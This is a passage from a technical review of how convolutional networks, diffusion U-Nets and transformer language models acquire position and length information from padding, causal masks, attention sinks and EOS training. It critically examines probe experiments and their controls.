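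The networks' original training task also affected the results. When Islam and colleagues used versions of VGG16 trained to find the most eye-catching object or to label every pixel, the ramp score on photographs rose from 0.742 to 0.969 and 0.982, respectively. Both tasks require an output map, and location helps predict that map in typical photographs.

### Taking the padding away

To find the source of the information, Islam and colleagues removed all padding from VGG16 but kept the weights it had learned with padding. The ramp score fell from 0.742 to 0.381, and the score for the central spot from 0.814 to 0.359.

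The score may have dropped because the network lost the zeros at its borders, or because it was running without the padding it was trained with. Removing the padding made its feature maps much smaller and changed their contents, so some of the drop may reflect features that were worse in general. The remaining 0.381 is also hard to interpret because the test used photographs. Deep features can recognize sky or grass, which tend to appear in particular parts of a picture, so they may reveal position even without padding.

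In *Position, Padding and Predictions*, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) removed the first problem by training a separate network for each kind of padding. Besides zero and circular padding, they tried reflection, which mirrors the pixels beside the edge, and replication, which repeats the edge pixel. They used a five-layer version of VGG and probed its last layer.

| Padding during training | Ramp | Central spot |
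|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0.406 | 0.591 |
| Circular | 0.296 | 0.455 |
| Replication | 0.218 | 0.396 |
| Reflection | 0.212 | 0.409 |
| None | 0.204 | 0.429 |

Zero padding did better than these alternatives on both targets, so the earlier drop was probably not just damage from removing padding after training. Replication and reflection padding barely differed from the unpadded baseline. Circular padding did better than the baseline. The left and right edges of a photograph rarely match, so wrapping the image around creates a visible seam, and Islam and colleagues suggest that this jump in values reveals the border. This is consistent with the proof that circular padding keeps a network equivariant, because the seam is part of the wrapped image and would disappear if the image were blank.

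### Accuracy as evidence for position

Islam and colleagues also reported in 2020 that networks trained from scratch without padding did worse at finding salient objects and labeling pixels. Murase, Suganuma and Okatani (2020), in *How Can CNNs Use Image Position for Segmentation?*, objected that removing padding also shrinks the feature maps. VGG16's last one goes from 7 × 7 to 1 × 1, which could hurt accuracy far more than the loss of position information. They also doubted that location is generally useful in photographs, since any benefit on standard datasets may only reflect how people take pictures.

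Their own experiments avoided the shrinking by comparing zero padding with reflection padding. They chose medical scans, in which organs appear in similar places, and trained a U-Net, a convolutional network that labels every pixel. On clean chest X-rays and heart scans, the type of padding made no difference, and adding each pixel's coordinates to the input made little. On the X-rays, the Dice coefficient, which measures overlap with the correct outlines and equals 1 for a perfect match, was 0.967 without coordinates and 0.965 with them.

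Position information mattered more when the image was harder to read. After Murase and colleagues added noise to the X-rays, the network with reflection padding did worse than the one with zero padding, and supplying coordinates removed the gap. Coordinates also helped a network with only four convolutional layers, raising its overlap score on clean X-rays from just above 0.5 to about 0.9. That network had zero padding, but its layers carry the padding's effect only three pixels into an image 256 pixels wide.

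The follow-up by Islam and colleagues largely confirms the objection about map size. They placed small photographs in random cells of a 7 × 7 grid on a colored canvas and trained networks to mark and label the photograph. On a black canvas, a padded network scored 64.1 percent for overlap and an unpadded one 9.2 percent. Enlarging the unpadded network's maps to the original size raised its score to 61.9 percent, so most of the loss had come from the smaller maps. On a white canvas, the same enlargement raised the score from 9.6 to 49.2 percent, still well below the padded network's 58.6.

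The color of the canvas had a large effect on networks without padding. In a 13 × 13 grid, networks that only had to name the object in the photograph reached these accuracies:

| Canvas | With zero padding | Without padding |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 81.7% | 78.8% |
| Average color of the photographs | 80.5% | 48.7% |
| White | 79.7% | 24.9% |

Islam and colleagues conclude that black pixels provide position information much as padded zeros do. Their results are good evidence that border values matter, but only indirect evidence about position. On most of the canvas, the black pixels mark the edges of the small photograph rather than those of the whole image. The task also doesn't require location information, since any photograph can appear in any cell. The paper also notes that white and average-colored canvases create noisy activations around the photograph, which could lower accuracy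 without any loss of position information.

In more realistic tasks, the follow-up found that zero padding could help or hurt. For labeling street scenes, zero and reflection padding scored almost the same overall (74.0 and 73.9 percent), and zeros did slightly better in the outer 5 percent of the image (72.6 against 71.9). For recognizing surface textures, where location should be irrelevant, reflection did better. On one dataset, a ResNet-50 reached 85.0 percent with reflection and 81.7 percent with zeros. Position information might have lowered accuracy here, but the artificial edge that zeros create could also have done so by disturbing the texture itself.

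*Some Modifications to Our End-to-End UAV Planner* (2026) describes a network that plans a drone's path and originally received explicit information about which direction each part of the image represents. Removing this information did not noticeably hurt performance. The paper attributes this to zero padding, citing the 2020 probe. That explanation is plausible, but the probe shows only that position can be decoded from other networks, not that this planner uses it.

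### How reliable is the probe?

Lin, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Unveiling The Mask of Position-Information Pattern Through the Mist of Image Features*, repeated the probe on five separately trained networks for each type of padding. The scores varied too much to rank the paddings. For ResNet50 and a central spot, scores averaged 0.329 with zeros, 0.293 with reflection and 0.347 with replication, with standard deviations of about 0.2. Training the probe several times on the same network produced a similar spread. An untrained VGG-19 scored 0.518 and a trained one 0.142, although Lin and colleagues' other measurements showed that the effect of padding grew during training.

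This weakens the ranking in the 2021 follow-up, where zero padding beat circular padding by 0.11 on the ramp and the table doesn't report the variation between runs. It matters much less for the main 2020 result, because the gap between 0.0 and 0.99 on blank images is far larger than the variation Lin and colleagues found, and an unpadded probe on a blank image can't produce a ramp by chance.

They also found a flaw in a test by Kayhan and van Gemert, in which a network had to tell whether a red square was to the left or right of a green one. During training, the squares were in the upper half of the image for one answer and the lower half for the other. Switching the halves after training shows whether the network relied on location. After the switch, a network with full convolution got 89 percent right on a black background but only 5 percent on a gray one. This agrees with the condition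 derived earlier, that full convolution hides location only if the area around the object is exactly zero. With ordinary circular padding, switching the halves made no difference on either background.

As a replacement for the probe, Lin and colleagues proposed a measure that needs no training. They cropped pictures from 480 large satellite images and ran each crop through the network twice. In one run, the network padded the crop as usual. In the other, the surrounding pixels came from the real image, which they call optimal padding. If $F(\hat{s}_n)$ are the features of crop $n$ with ordinary padding and $F(s_n^\dagger)$ those with real surroundings, the measure is

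$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\mu\big(\mathbb{E}_n\,\lVert F(s_n^\dagger) - F(\hat{s}_n)\rVert_1\big)}{\sigma\big(F(\hat{s}_n)\big)},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation over positions in the feature map. It compares the change that padding causes with the normal variation in the features. The table gives its value before and after training.

| Padding | VGG-19 | ResNet50 | EfficientNet |
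|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0.07 → 1.23 | 0.09 → 0.82 | 0.51 → 0.76 |
| Circular | 0.00 → 1.15 | 0.05 → 0.70 | 0.30 → 0.43 |
| Reflection | 0.00 → 1.20 | 0.03 → 0.70 | 0.22 → 0.47 |
| Replication | 0.00 → 1.25 | 0.02 → 0.75 | 0.26 → 0.53 |
| Random | 0.00 → 1.24 | 0.03 → 0.66 | 0.36 → 0.57 |

The last row describes a padding that Lin and colleagues designed to have no fixed pattern. It uses random values that match the brightness and contrast of nearby pixels. Training still produced a strong effect, most of it within the first ten passes through the data, and the effect was usually largest in the corners. They conclude that the position pattern comes mainly from learning and depends less on the padding scheme.

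The results support this conclusion for VGG-19 and ResNet50, where training changed the measure far more than the choice of padding did. They support it less well for EfficientNet, where trained networks scored 0.76 with zero padding and 0.43 with circular padding, a larger difference than training made with either padding. Lin and colleagues caution that their measure can't be used to compare different architectures.

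The measure also includes effects of padding that may not reveal position. It takes the size of each image's difference before averaging, so a change that varies from image to image counts as much as a constant pattern that could serve as a coordinate. A high value therefore shows that padding strongly affects the features, but not that another layer could determine a pixel's location from them.

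Lin and colleagues go further and argue that networks develop the pattern because it helps them learn. The pattern's growth during training is consistent with this, but it could also grow because training makes features more sensitive to any change in their surroundings. The classification accuracies give little sign that padding with zeros in particular helps. VGG-19 reached 74.1 percent with zero padding and 74.5 percent with circular padding, and ResNet50 reached 75.7 and 76.1 percent.

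Networks can also learn position from cues other than the border. In *An Investigation on The Position Encoding in Vision-Based Dynamics Prediction* (2024), networks used random numbers, fixed throughout training, to learn to predict how objects move. Each location had its own number, so the networks could use the numbers to tell locations apart. With these numbers as input, four types of padding performed about equally well in networks with bias weights.

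### Position inside an image generator

Diffusion models create an image by starting with random noise and removing it in small steps. Stable Diffusion 2.1 uses a U-Net to remove the noise. The U-Net's attention layers have no position encodings, so Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2025) expected all position information to come from padding in the convolutional layers (*Exploring Position Encoding in Diffusion U-Net for Training-free High-resolution Image Generation*).

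In theory, zeros from padding should be especially informative in noisy images. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (2024) points out that a pixel in a noisy image has no chance of being exactly zero. A patch that contains exact zeros must therefore lie at the border, and their arrangement narrows down where. In a photograph, by contrast, a black object could look like padding.

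Zhou and colleagues fitted a linear layer to predict each position's coordinates, scaled from 0 to 1, from the features in the U-Net's last layer at the first step. They report the mean squared error, so lower values mean more position information. Always predicting the middle of the image would give an error of about 0.083, and random features gave 0.077.

| Padding | Mean squared error | Typical error as a share of image width |
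|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0.0063 | 8% |
| Replication | 0.0222 | 15% |
| Circular | 0.0333 | 18% |
| Reflection | 0.0357 | 19% |

Zero padding again clearly did better than the other three types, but this comparison has the same weakness as stripping VGG16. The model had been trained with zero padding, so switching to another type also put it in conditions it hadn't been trained on. The main results come from a single prompt and one random seed. Zhou and colleagues also tried two other prompts and report no significant differences. For one of these prompts, the printed error with zero padding is 0.089, which is higher than with circular padding but is probably a misprint.

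The error also seems to have been measured on the same feature map used to fit the linear layer. With enough features and few positions, such a layer can fit any target. This happened in the middle of the U-Net, where the maps are small and the error was 0.000 with both zero and circular padding. The last layer has many more positions, and random features gave a poor result there, so overfitting explains little of its score.

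The advantage of zero padding disappeared as the image took shape. At the halfway point, the error was 0.0153 with zero padding and 0.0295 with circular padding. At the last step, it was 0.0197 with both. Zhou and colleagues connect this to earlier findings that diffusion models settle an image's layout in the first steps.

When the model generated an image twice as wide and high as usual, the error in the central region was 0.039, compared with 0.006 for a whole image of normal size. In the larger image, the same number of layers has to carry the border's effect twice as far.

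To test whether the model uses this information, Zhou and colleagues also inserted strips of zeros into its feature maps. The generated image split along the strips into separate scenes, and the model placed sky or ground depending on which side the zeros were on. This is stronger evidence than the probe result that the model uses the information, although the zeros also prevent neighboring regions from exchanging information.

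### Newer probes and better controls

Recent probing work has focused on vision transformers, whose designers usually supply the position of each image patch deliberately. *How Vision Transformers Represent Position* (2026) trained linear probes to identify which of 196 positions a patch occupied. In a model trained to classify images, accuracy was 100 percent in the early layers and fell to 8.1 percent at the input to the last layer. VGG16, a convolutional network, showed the opposite trend, with more position information in its deeper stages. The difference makes sense because a transformer receives position at the start and can lose it in later layers, whereas a convolutional network has to spread it inward from the image border.

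The same paper split the activations into component features and set 20 features related to position to zero. Probe accuracy immediately fell from 100 to 21.5 percent and didn't recover in later layers. Setting 20 random features to zero had almost no effect. Most of the linearly readable position information therefore depended on a small set of features.

*What DINO saw* (2026) again used ramps like those of 2020, but trained the probe on only some of an image's patches, typically about 2.5 percent, and measured how well it predicted the rest. The researchers also used textures and white noise, which offer few clues from the layout of a scene. A small nonlinear probe showed the same trends as the linear one.

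Another useful control is a network with random weights. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) used linear probes on DINOv3, a vision transformer, to read the positions of objects in artificial scenes. The probes explained 88 percent of the variance. Well-tuned probes on an untrained copy of the network still explained 66 percent. Much of the score therefore did not depend on training, though the trained network was still clearly better for the positions of animals.

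## Reading position and length out of language models

A causal mask gives every text an edge, as a border of zeros does for an image, because the first token has nothing before it. In 2022, Haviv and colleagues tested how well language models do when the mask is their only source of position information. They trained transformers with and without position encodings and compared their perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between at each step (lower is better). They also trained models without a causal mask, which fill in hidden words from the text on both sides.

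| Position encoding | Causal, 125 million parameters | Causal, 1.3 billion parameters | Fill-in-the-blank, no causal mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.15 | 13.10 | 147.18 |
| Learned vector for each position | 22.04 | 13.05 | 4.06 |
| Sines and cosines | 21.49 | 12.93 | 4.07 |
| ALiBi | 19.94 | 12.51 | 4.00 |

Without encodings, the largest causal model was only 0.05 points worse than the version with learned position vectors. ALiBi did clearly better, and its lead over no encodings grew from 0.33 points on texts of 256 tokens to 0.81 on texts of 2,048. More recently, *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* found that a model with RoPE had a lower loss than one without encodings throughout training. The paper attributes this to position information developing slowly when the model has to build it from the mask.

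The fill-in-the-blank model failed without encodings, as we would expect from the proof that attention without a mask can't recover word order.

### Probing models without encodings

Haviv and colleagues tested whether the causal model had made up for the missing encodings by freezing its weights and training a separate probe on each of its 24 layers. Each probe was a small two-layer network that predicted a token's position, from 0 to 1,023. Always predicting the middle position would give an average error of 256 positions.

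In the first layer of the model without position encodings, the probe did no better than chance. Within four layers, probes could read position more accurately than they could from the model with ALiBi, which encodes only the distance between tokens. By the middle of the network, they did about as well as on the model with learned position vectors. Accuracy fell in the last layers of every model. The probes' guesses were also less precise for later tokens, as the proofs would suggest.

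Haviv and colleagues then tested whether the model depends on word order. When they shuffled all the tokens before a target token, the average loss on the target rose from about 4 to about 11. They conclude that the model uses the position information it acquires. But the shuffle usually replaces the word directly before the target, which would hurt even a model that ignored the order of all the other words. A model can also be sensitive to order without using the absolute position that the probe reads.

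*Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* (Hu, Hu et al., November 2026) compared models with 345 million parameters that were trained on texts of about 8,000 tokens and differed only in their position encoding. Absolute position was easier to read from the model with no position encoding than from the one with HoPE, a variant of RoPE that keeps only the fast rotations. Averaged over the layers, a probe's error was 47 percent lower than that of a constant guess without encodings and 15 percent lower with HoPE. One possible reason is that a model with HoPE can get word order from relative distances, so it has less need to compute each token's absolute position.

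The score without encodings had been 40 percent a third of the way through training, so the model kept developing this information after that point. However, the information was partly specific to the length of the training texts. When Hu and colleagues applied the same probes to longer texts, the middle-layer probes stayed fairly accurate up to about 16,000 tokens and then got worse.

### Position before any training

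These models had all been trained on text, so their probe results can't separate what the mask provides from what the models learned. *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models* avoids this problem by using the random, frozen transformer described earlier. It had 12 layers and received sequences of 512 random vectors, newly drawn each time so the probe couldn't memorize them. Positions 10 and 400 therefore differed only in how many vectors the mask let them attend to.

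The probe's average error was below 128, the average error of always guessing the middle position. The paper attributes this result to the falling variance of the attention outputs, derived earlier. It also reports that in a model trained on web text without positional encodings, the variance in the lowest layer still fell with position much as predicted, but the higher layers departed from the prediction. The mask supplies a position signal before training begins, and training then changes that signal in most of the network.

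### Variance or similarity?

*Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy, 2025) gives a second account that also starts from the averaging that the mask causes. Zuo and colleagues observed that nearby tokens end up with similar vectors because they average over almost the same earlier tokens. A model could use these similarities to work out which tokens are near each other.

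A simple case shows how the two accounts are related. Suppose that every token spreads its attention evenly and that the value vectors are independent and have length 1. The output at position $m$ is then the average of the first $m$ vectors. For two positions $m \le n$, the averages have $m$ vectors in common, so their inner product is approximately

$$o_m \cdot o_n \approx m \cdot \frac{1}{m} \cdot \frac{1}{n} = \frac{1}{n}.$$

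With $m = n$, this gives the squared length of a single output, which shrinks with position as the variance account requires. Dividing the inner product by both outputs' lengths gives their cosine similarity, $\sqrt{m/n}$, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. The tenth output has a similarity of 0.95 with the 11th and 0.71 with the 20th. Both signals are therefore present in an untrained model, and the accounts differ mainly on which one is still useful after training.

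Zuo and colleagues trained six-layer transformers without position encodings on four tasks with short strings of digits, such as adding two numbers or reversing a sequence. For each token, they counted how often the nearer of two earlier tokens had the more similar vector. They used a corresponding score to measure how consistently the variance put the tokens in order. Each score is about 0.5 for random values. The table shows both scores for the last layer.

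| Task | Similarity, before → after training | Variance, before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| Adding | 1.00 → 0.85 | 0.98 → 0.51 |
| Reversing | 0.99 → 0.83 | 0.97 → 0.63 |
| Finding a digit | 0.99 → 0.83 | 0.98 → 0.85 |
| Ordering | 1.00 → 0.76 | 0.98 → 0.43 |

Training weakened both signals, but in three of the four tasks it weakened the variance signal much more than the similarity pattern. The similarity pattern did not appear in a transformer without a causal mask. It also largely disappeared in untrained models when the initial weights were ten times larger than usual, presumably because attention was no longer spread almost evenly.

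The earlier paper's probes could read position directly from the activations of an untrained transformer, but Zuo and colleagues' probes did poorly with the same kind of input. The test data may explain the difference. Zuo and colleagues trained their probes on strings of the digits 5 to 9 and tested them on strings of the digits 0 to 4. An average over many tokens ends up near the mean of the vectors for the five digits in use, and this mean differs between the two sets. A probe that had learned to recognize the first mean would therefore fail on the second. In the earlier experiment, the training and test vectors came from the same random distribution.

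Zuo and colleagues' most accurate probe received each token's similarity to the last token in the sequence. A causal model can't compute this similarity at the earlier token's position, because the last token is hidden there. It can make the comparison only at the last position, so the result shows that the model could estimate there how far back the other tokens are, but not that every token carries its own position. Zuo and colleagues also note that neither signal fully explains how their models solve position-dependent tasks without errors.

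Their sequences had only about 30 tokens, and the similarity signal weakens in longer texts. Dawes, Alonso and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention* that at position 1,000, two tokens ten places apart share 99 percent of the vectors they average. The formula above gives the two tokens a similarity of 0.995. In untrained models with texts of 8,000 tokens, the researchers found the later vectors so alike that similarity no longer distinguished most distances.

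Many recent models avoid this problem by alternating ordinary attention with sliding-window attention, in which each token attends only to the last $w$ tokens. Two tokens at distance $d$ then have $w - d$ vectors in common wherever they are in the text, so their similarity is about $1 - d/w$. With a window of 64, it is 0.98 for neighbors and 0.5 for tokens 32 places apart. Dawes and colleagues trained such models with 350 million parameters and found that training strengthened the preference for nearby tokens. They add that Puvvada and colleagues (2025) could read absolute position from models with ordinary attention in every layer, but not from models that alternate the two types. A sliding window mainly provides information about distances between tokens, whereas the mask provides information about a token's distance from the start of the text.

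### Absolute position in models with RoPE

Most current language models do have a position encoding, usually RoPE, which should make attention scores depend only on content and distance. Ruscio and colleagues measured how far Llama, Qwen and Mistral models depart from this. They took 64 Wikipedia passages of 256 tokens each, sampled 4,000 pairs of tokens for every attention head, and fitted two regressions to the scores. The first has a separate free value for each distance, so it can reproduce any pattern that depends on distance alone. The second also includes the absolute positions $i$ and $j$ of the two tokens. The measure is the additional share of the variance that the second regression explains:

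$$\Delta R^2 = R^2(\text{distance},\, i,\, j) - R^2(\text{distance}).$$

If tokens a given distance apart get the same average score everywhere in the text, $\Delta R^2$ is 0. If that score drifts steadily up or down along the text, $\Delta R^2$ is positive. The free values for distance matter because RoPE's scores are sums of cosines, which a straight line would fit badly, and the regression might then wrongly credit absolute position with some of the variance. Because $i$ and $j$ enter only as straight lines, the measure misses most irregular effects, such as a preference for every tenth token.

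Averaged over all heads, $\Delta R^2$ was 0.014 in Llama-3.2-3B, 0.015 in Qwen-2.5-3B and 0.018 in Mistral-7B. Absolute position thus explains, on average, less than 2 percent of the variance beyond what distance explains, although $\Delta R^2$ reached 0.11 in individual heads in Qwen and 0.24 in Mistral. In the smaller Llama-3.2-1B, random tokens gave about the same value as real text, so the effect doesn't come from regularities in how articles begin.

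When Ruscio and colleagues then removed the causal mask from the trained models, 35 percent of the effect remained in Llama-3.2-3B, 9 percent in Qwen and 12 percent in Mistral. They attribute the part that disappeared to the softmax denominator and the rest to position information in the residual stream. Disabling RoPE instead of removing the mask made the effect two to three times larger, so RoPE isn't the source of the absolute position information and seems to hide some of what the residual stream already contains.

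Most of the effect is at the beginning of the text. The table gives $\Delta R^2$ with and without the mask, by the position of the attending token.

| Position | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 0.296 → 0.114 | 0.254 → 0.050 | 0.313 → 0.161 |
| 5–11 | 0.080 → 0.090 | 0.065 → 0.015 | 0.070 → 0.078 |
| 12–24 | 0.032 → 0.036 | 0.027 → 0.005 | 0.036 → 0.033 |
| 25–49 | 0.016 → 0.018 | 0.016 → 0.003 | 0.017 → 0.016 |
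| 50–99 | 0.011 → 0.010 | 0.011 → 0.002 | 0.012 → 0.008 |
| 100–199 | 0.008 → 0.005 | 0.007 → 0.001 | 0.008 → 0.002 |
| 200–255 | 0.003 → 0.001 | 0.003 → 0.001 | 0.003 → 0.001 |

Little of the effect remains after the first 25 tokens, which is what the growing denominator would produce. An attention sink could produce a similar profile, because the first token is a large share of the tokens an early token can attend to and a tiny share of those available to a late one. In Llama and Mistral, removing the mask made a large difference only for the first five tokens and almost none for the next 45.

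The percentages may misstate each source's contribution to the effect. Ruscio and colleagues also calculated the share left without the mask for each layer. It was between 50 and 70 percent in every layer of Llama, and in Mistral it rose from about 50 percent in the first layer to about 90 percent in the deeper ones. The overall share has to lie between the lowest and highest layer's shares, so it can't be 35 percent in Llama or 12 percent in Mistral if both calculations use the same quantity. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

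A second difficulty is that the paper's formula applies the measure to the scores before the softmax, but the denominator enters only in the softmax. If the regressions did use those scores, removing the mask could change the scores only by changing the activations in earlier layers.

Ruscio and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the two parts are additive. They didn't retrain the models, so the networks ran without a mask, which they had not been trained to do. As shown earlier, even an unmasked denominator can vary with position. Both sources probably contribute, but their proportions are unknown.

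### The first token as a landmark

To find out where the residual stream gets its position information, Ruscio and colleagues looked at position 0. In Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral, that position always holds the BOS token, whose activations are the same in every text because it attends only to itself. Its activation vectors also have about 14 times the norm of typical vectors later in the text.

When the causal mask was removed from Llama-3.2-3B, some of the effect remained in the first five positions. Replacing the BOS embedding with that of a random token removed 40 percent of this remaining effect, so the BOS token is an important source of early position information. But without the mask, position 0 can attend to the whole text, and its activations are no longer fixed. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the information travels through the fixed activations at position 0 in the normal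 model.

Replacing the activation at position 0 with an average from the middle of the same text reduced the effect by 22 percent when done in a single middle layer, but increased it by 28 percent when done in every layer. Ruscio and colleagues suggest that the replacements made the activation at position 0, which is normally constant, vary between texts.

In these models, the first token is usually also the attention sink, so nearly every later token attends to it. Ruscio and colleagues tested whether such positions hold a summary of the text by training classifiers to identify which of four topics a passage was about from the activation at one position. At the most attended positions, which were in Qwen, accuracy was 22 percent, slightly below the chance level of 25. The best accuracy, 42 percent, came from a position in Mistral that received less than 1 percent of the attention. These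 figures are rough because there were only 64 passages, and the paper elsewhere gives 36 percent for Qwen's first position. A BOS token at position 0 can't reveal the topic, because its vector is the same in every text.

The sink carries the identity of its own token. Qwen doesn't add a BOS token, so its first token varies from text to text. In two heads that attend almost entirely to position 0, the first token's identity explained 91 and 86 percent of the variance in the main component of each head's output. When the researchers moved the BOS token to position 8 in Llama and Mistral, a strong sink appeared there.

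They also tried to remove absolute position from Llama-3.2-1B directly:

| What they removed | Reduction in $\Delta R^2$ |
|---|---|
| The direction in the residual stream that best predicts position | 3% |
| The 52 heads that attend most to the sink | 8% |
| 52 random heads | 17% |

Removing the random heads, the control, had about twice the effect of removing the sink-reading heads, so these results give no sign that the sink-reading heads are especially important for the effect. The best direction accounts for 3 percent of the effect in this model, and Ruscio and colleagues attribute only 18 percent to the residual stream. By that estimate, it makes up about a sixth of the residual stream's contribution. The rest of that contribution must lie in other directions, so a probe that finds one good direction for position has found only a small part of what influences attention.

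Ruscio and colleagues didn't connect these effects to the models' outputs. The effects account for less than 2 percent of the variance on average, so they could have little influence on the outputs.

### Length that leaks from the structure

In a causal model, the position of the latest token is also the length of the text so far, so evidence about one is evidence about the other. Length can also leak from much simpler designs, such as averaging the vectors of a sentence's words, which was a common way to represent sentences before transformers. Averaging discards word order, and dividing by the number of words would seem to discard length too.

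In *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016) trained classifiers to sort Wikipedia sentences into eight ranges of length, representing each sentence only by the average of its word vectors. The classifiers were right 45 to 65 percent of the time, depending on the number of dimensions in the vectors, compared with 20 percent for always choosing the most common range. To test whether the classifiers were relying on words typical of long sentences, the researchers replaced every word with a random one from the dictionary. Accuracy fell only slightly.

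Sentence length leaks through the same shrinkage that reveals position under a causal mask. Adi and colleagues confirmed that the norm of the average vector fell as sentences grew longer. The leak persists when the words are random, so we can attribute most of it to the averaging.

Padding tokens can reveal length too. Language models usually process texts in batches, and software adds padding tokens to the shorter texts until all have the same length. The attention mask should hide this padding from the model, but programming errors sometimes expose it. The number of visible padding tokens then equals the difference in length between the longest text in the batch and the current one, so the model's activations could depend on both lengths.

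Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Tokens, Loud Effects*, imitated this error in ten models by placing up to 128 visible padding tokens before a prompt. This shifted the activations away from their normal values, most strongly in two Llama 2 models and two small Qwen models, while the Gemma models changed little. The researchers didn't train a probe to read the number of padding tokens from the activations, so the experiment doesn't show that this can be done.

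Designers of text-to-image models often leave padding visible to the model on purpose. *Padding Tone* (2025) examined six such models by replacing either the prompt tokens or the padding tokens with neutral padding. In some, the padding tokens had absorbed information from the prompt and influenced the image. When a system pads every prompt to the same length, the amount of padding also reveals the prompt's length.

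### Length that training rewards

A model may also track how much it has written because this helps it predict the end-of-sequence (EOS) token, which language models normally produce to end a text. Newman, Hewitt and colleagues tested this effect in *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* (2020) by training pairs of models that differed only in whether their training data included EOS tokens. Most of the models were LSTMs, an older type of network that reads one token at a time and updates a running state.

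The first task used strings of nested brackets. When Newman and colleagues plotted the networks' states along the two directions in which they varied most, the states clustered by which brackets were still open. In the network trained with EOS tokens, each cluster was stretched out, and the state moved from one end to the other as the string went on. The researchers call these stretched clusters length manifolds. The network trained without EOS tokens didn't have them on strings of the usual length.

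Tracking length in this way made the EOS network worse at handling longer strings. On strings ten times longer than those in training, its states collected at the tips of the clusters or left them. It scored between 0.60 and 0.68 for closing brackets correctly, depending on the depth of nesting, while the network trained without EOS tokens scored between 0.86 and 0.98. The two networks had the same architecture, so the difference came from what they were rewarded for in training.

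Removing the EOS token doesn't always remove the reason to track length. In a second task, a network translated commands such as "turn left twice" into sequences of actions, and the versions with and without EOS both tracked position because they had to count the actions. Once EOS became the most probable next token, the EOS version's state stayed in one place, even when the researchers forced it to continue. On the standard test with longer sequences, the EOS version got 18 percent of the answers right when given the correct length, while the version without EOS got 61 percent. For transformers, the gap was much smaller, at 53 percent with EOS and 58 percent without.

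In translation from German to English, leaving out EOS tokens made no consistent difference. Newman and colleagues suspect that ordinary sentences contain other clues to their length. Their evidence that models track length comes mainly from plots of the two artificial tasks. For translation, such plots captured only 3 percent of the variance.

If a probe can predict the length of a response before the model writes it, the information must come from the prompt or the text so far, because later tokens don't exist yet and so can't leak through the causal mask. In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to predict response length from the activations at the last token of the prompt. For everyday questions and problems, the probes' error was 57 to 88 percent of the error from the best constant guess. With Llama-3.1-8B and a set of school math problems,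 the error was 42 tokens, compared with 59 for the constant guess.

Some of this comes from obvious properties of the prompt, since a simple regression on its length and vocabulary achieved about half of the probe's improvement. No prompt can fully predict an answer's length, because the same model gives answers of different lengths to the same question. When Merzouk and colleagues generated ten answers to each math problem, the answers differed from the typical length for that problem by about 35 tokens on average.

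During the answer, a probe that read the activations at every token had an error of 37 tokens. Counting down from the first estimate gave an error of 44 tokens, so the activations contain some information about the remaining length that the first estimate lacked. In Qwen3-4B, the estimate rose by 73 tokens on average when the model wrote "Wait", a word that often introduces a correction. The rise might reflect the extra work ahead, but the probe could also have learned to respond to that word alone.

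Merzouk and colleagues also shifted the activations of one Llama layer along the probe's direction during generation, which shortened the average answer from 227 to 155 tokens. Shifting them the opposite way lengthened it to 283. This is better evidence of a causal role than the probe alone, but they didn't compare the effect with that of random directions. They say that the direction can control length, but that they haven't shown that the unmodified model uses it.

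Other researchers have also decoded response length, often for practical purposes such as scheduling requests on a server. In *Jumping the Line* (2026), a small nonlinear probe predicted the length of Llama-8B's answers to general requests, which were limited to 512 tokens, with an average error of 49 tokens, compared with 174 for a constant guess. *Predicting LLM Output Length via Entropy-Guided Representations* (2026) also predicts length from the model's own activations, so it needs no separate model.

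Counting the tokens already written and predicting how many will follow seem to depend on different layers of a language model. *LARFT* (2026), which trains models to keep to a requested length, used probes on Qwen2.5-7B to read the length of the response at its first and last tokens. Shallow layers were enough at the last token, where the length is the number of tokens already written and the causal mask can supply it directly. At the first token, where predicting the length takes further processing of the prompt, the information appeared only in deep layers.

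A text diffusion model fills in all positions of a response at once and revises them over several steps, so its prediction of the response's length is visible in the output. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) describes a case in which the model was asked to explain photosynthesis in two sentences. After the first step, it assigned a probability of nearly 100 percent to padding at every position beyond 55, although many of the words were still undecided. The finished answer had 50 tokens. The model has learned to produce padding as part of its output, so the padding reveals a prediction about length, not a leak from the way the software arranges its inputs.

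## Units that carry position and what they mean for interpretability

A probe uses a whole layer at once, so it can't show which parts of a network hold position information or how those parts use it. To find out, researchers examine single units, such as a filter in a convolutional network, a neuron in a transformer's feed-forward layer or one token's vector. They can change or delete the unit and measure the effect on the output.

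### Filters that respond to padding

Zero padding puts an artificial edge around every feature map, and image networks contain many filters that detect edges. In *Padding Aware Neurons*, Garcia-Gasulla, Gimenez-Abalos and Martin-Torres (2023) looked for what they call padding-aware neurons, filters that respond to this border differently than to any edge inside the picture.

They ran photographs through three classifiers trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled images. For each filter, they collected the activations on the top row, bottom row, left column, right column and remaining center of the feature map. They compared each border with the center using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is 0 if two sets of values have the same distribution and 1 if they don't overlap. Ordinary edge detectors can score high on this test because most of the center contains no edges. They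 therefore compared each border again with only the most extreme central activations, using the same number of values from each. Edge detectors usually fail this second test because they respond at least as strongly to edges in the picture as to the border. To count as padding-aware, a neuron had to score above 0.5 on both tests.

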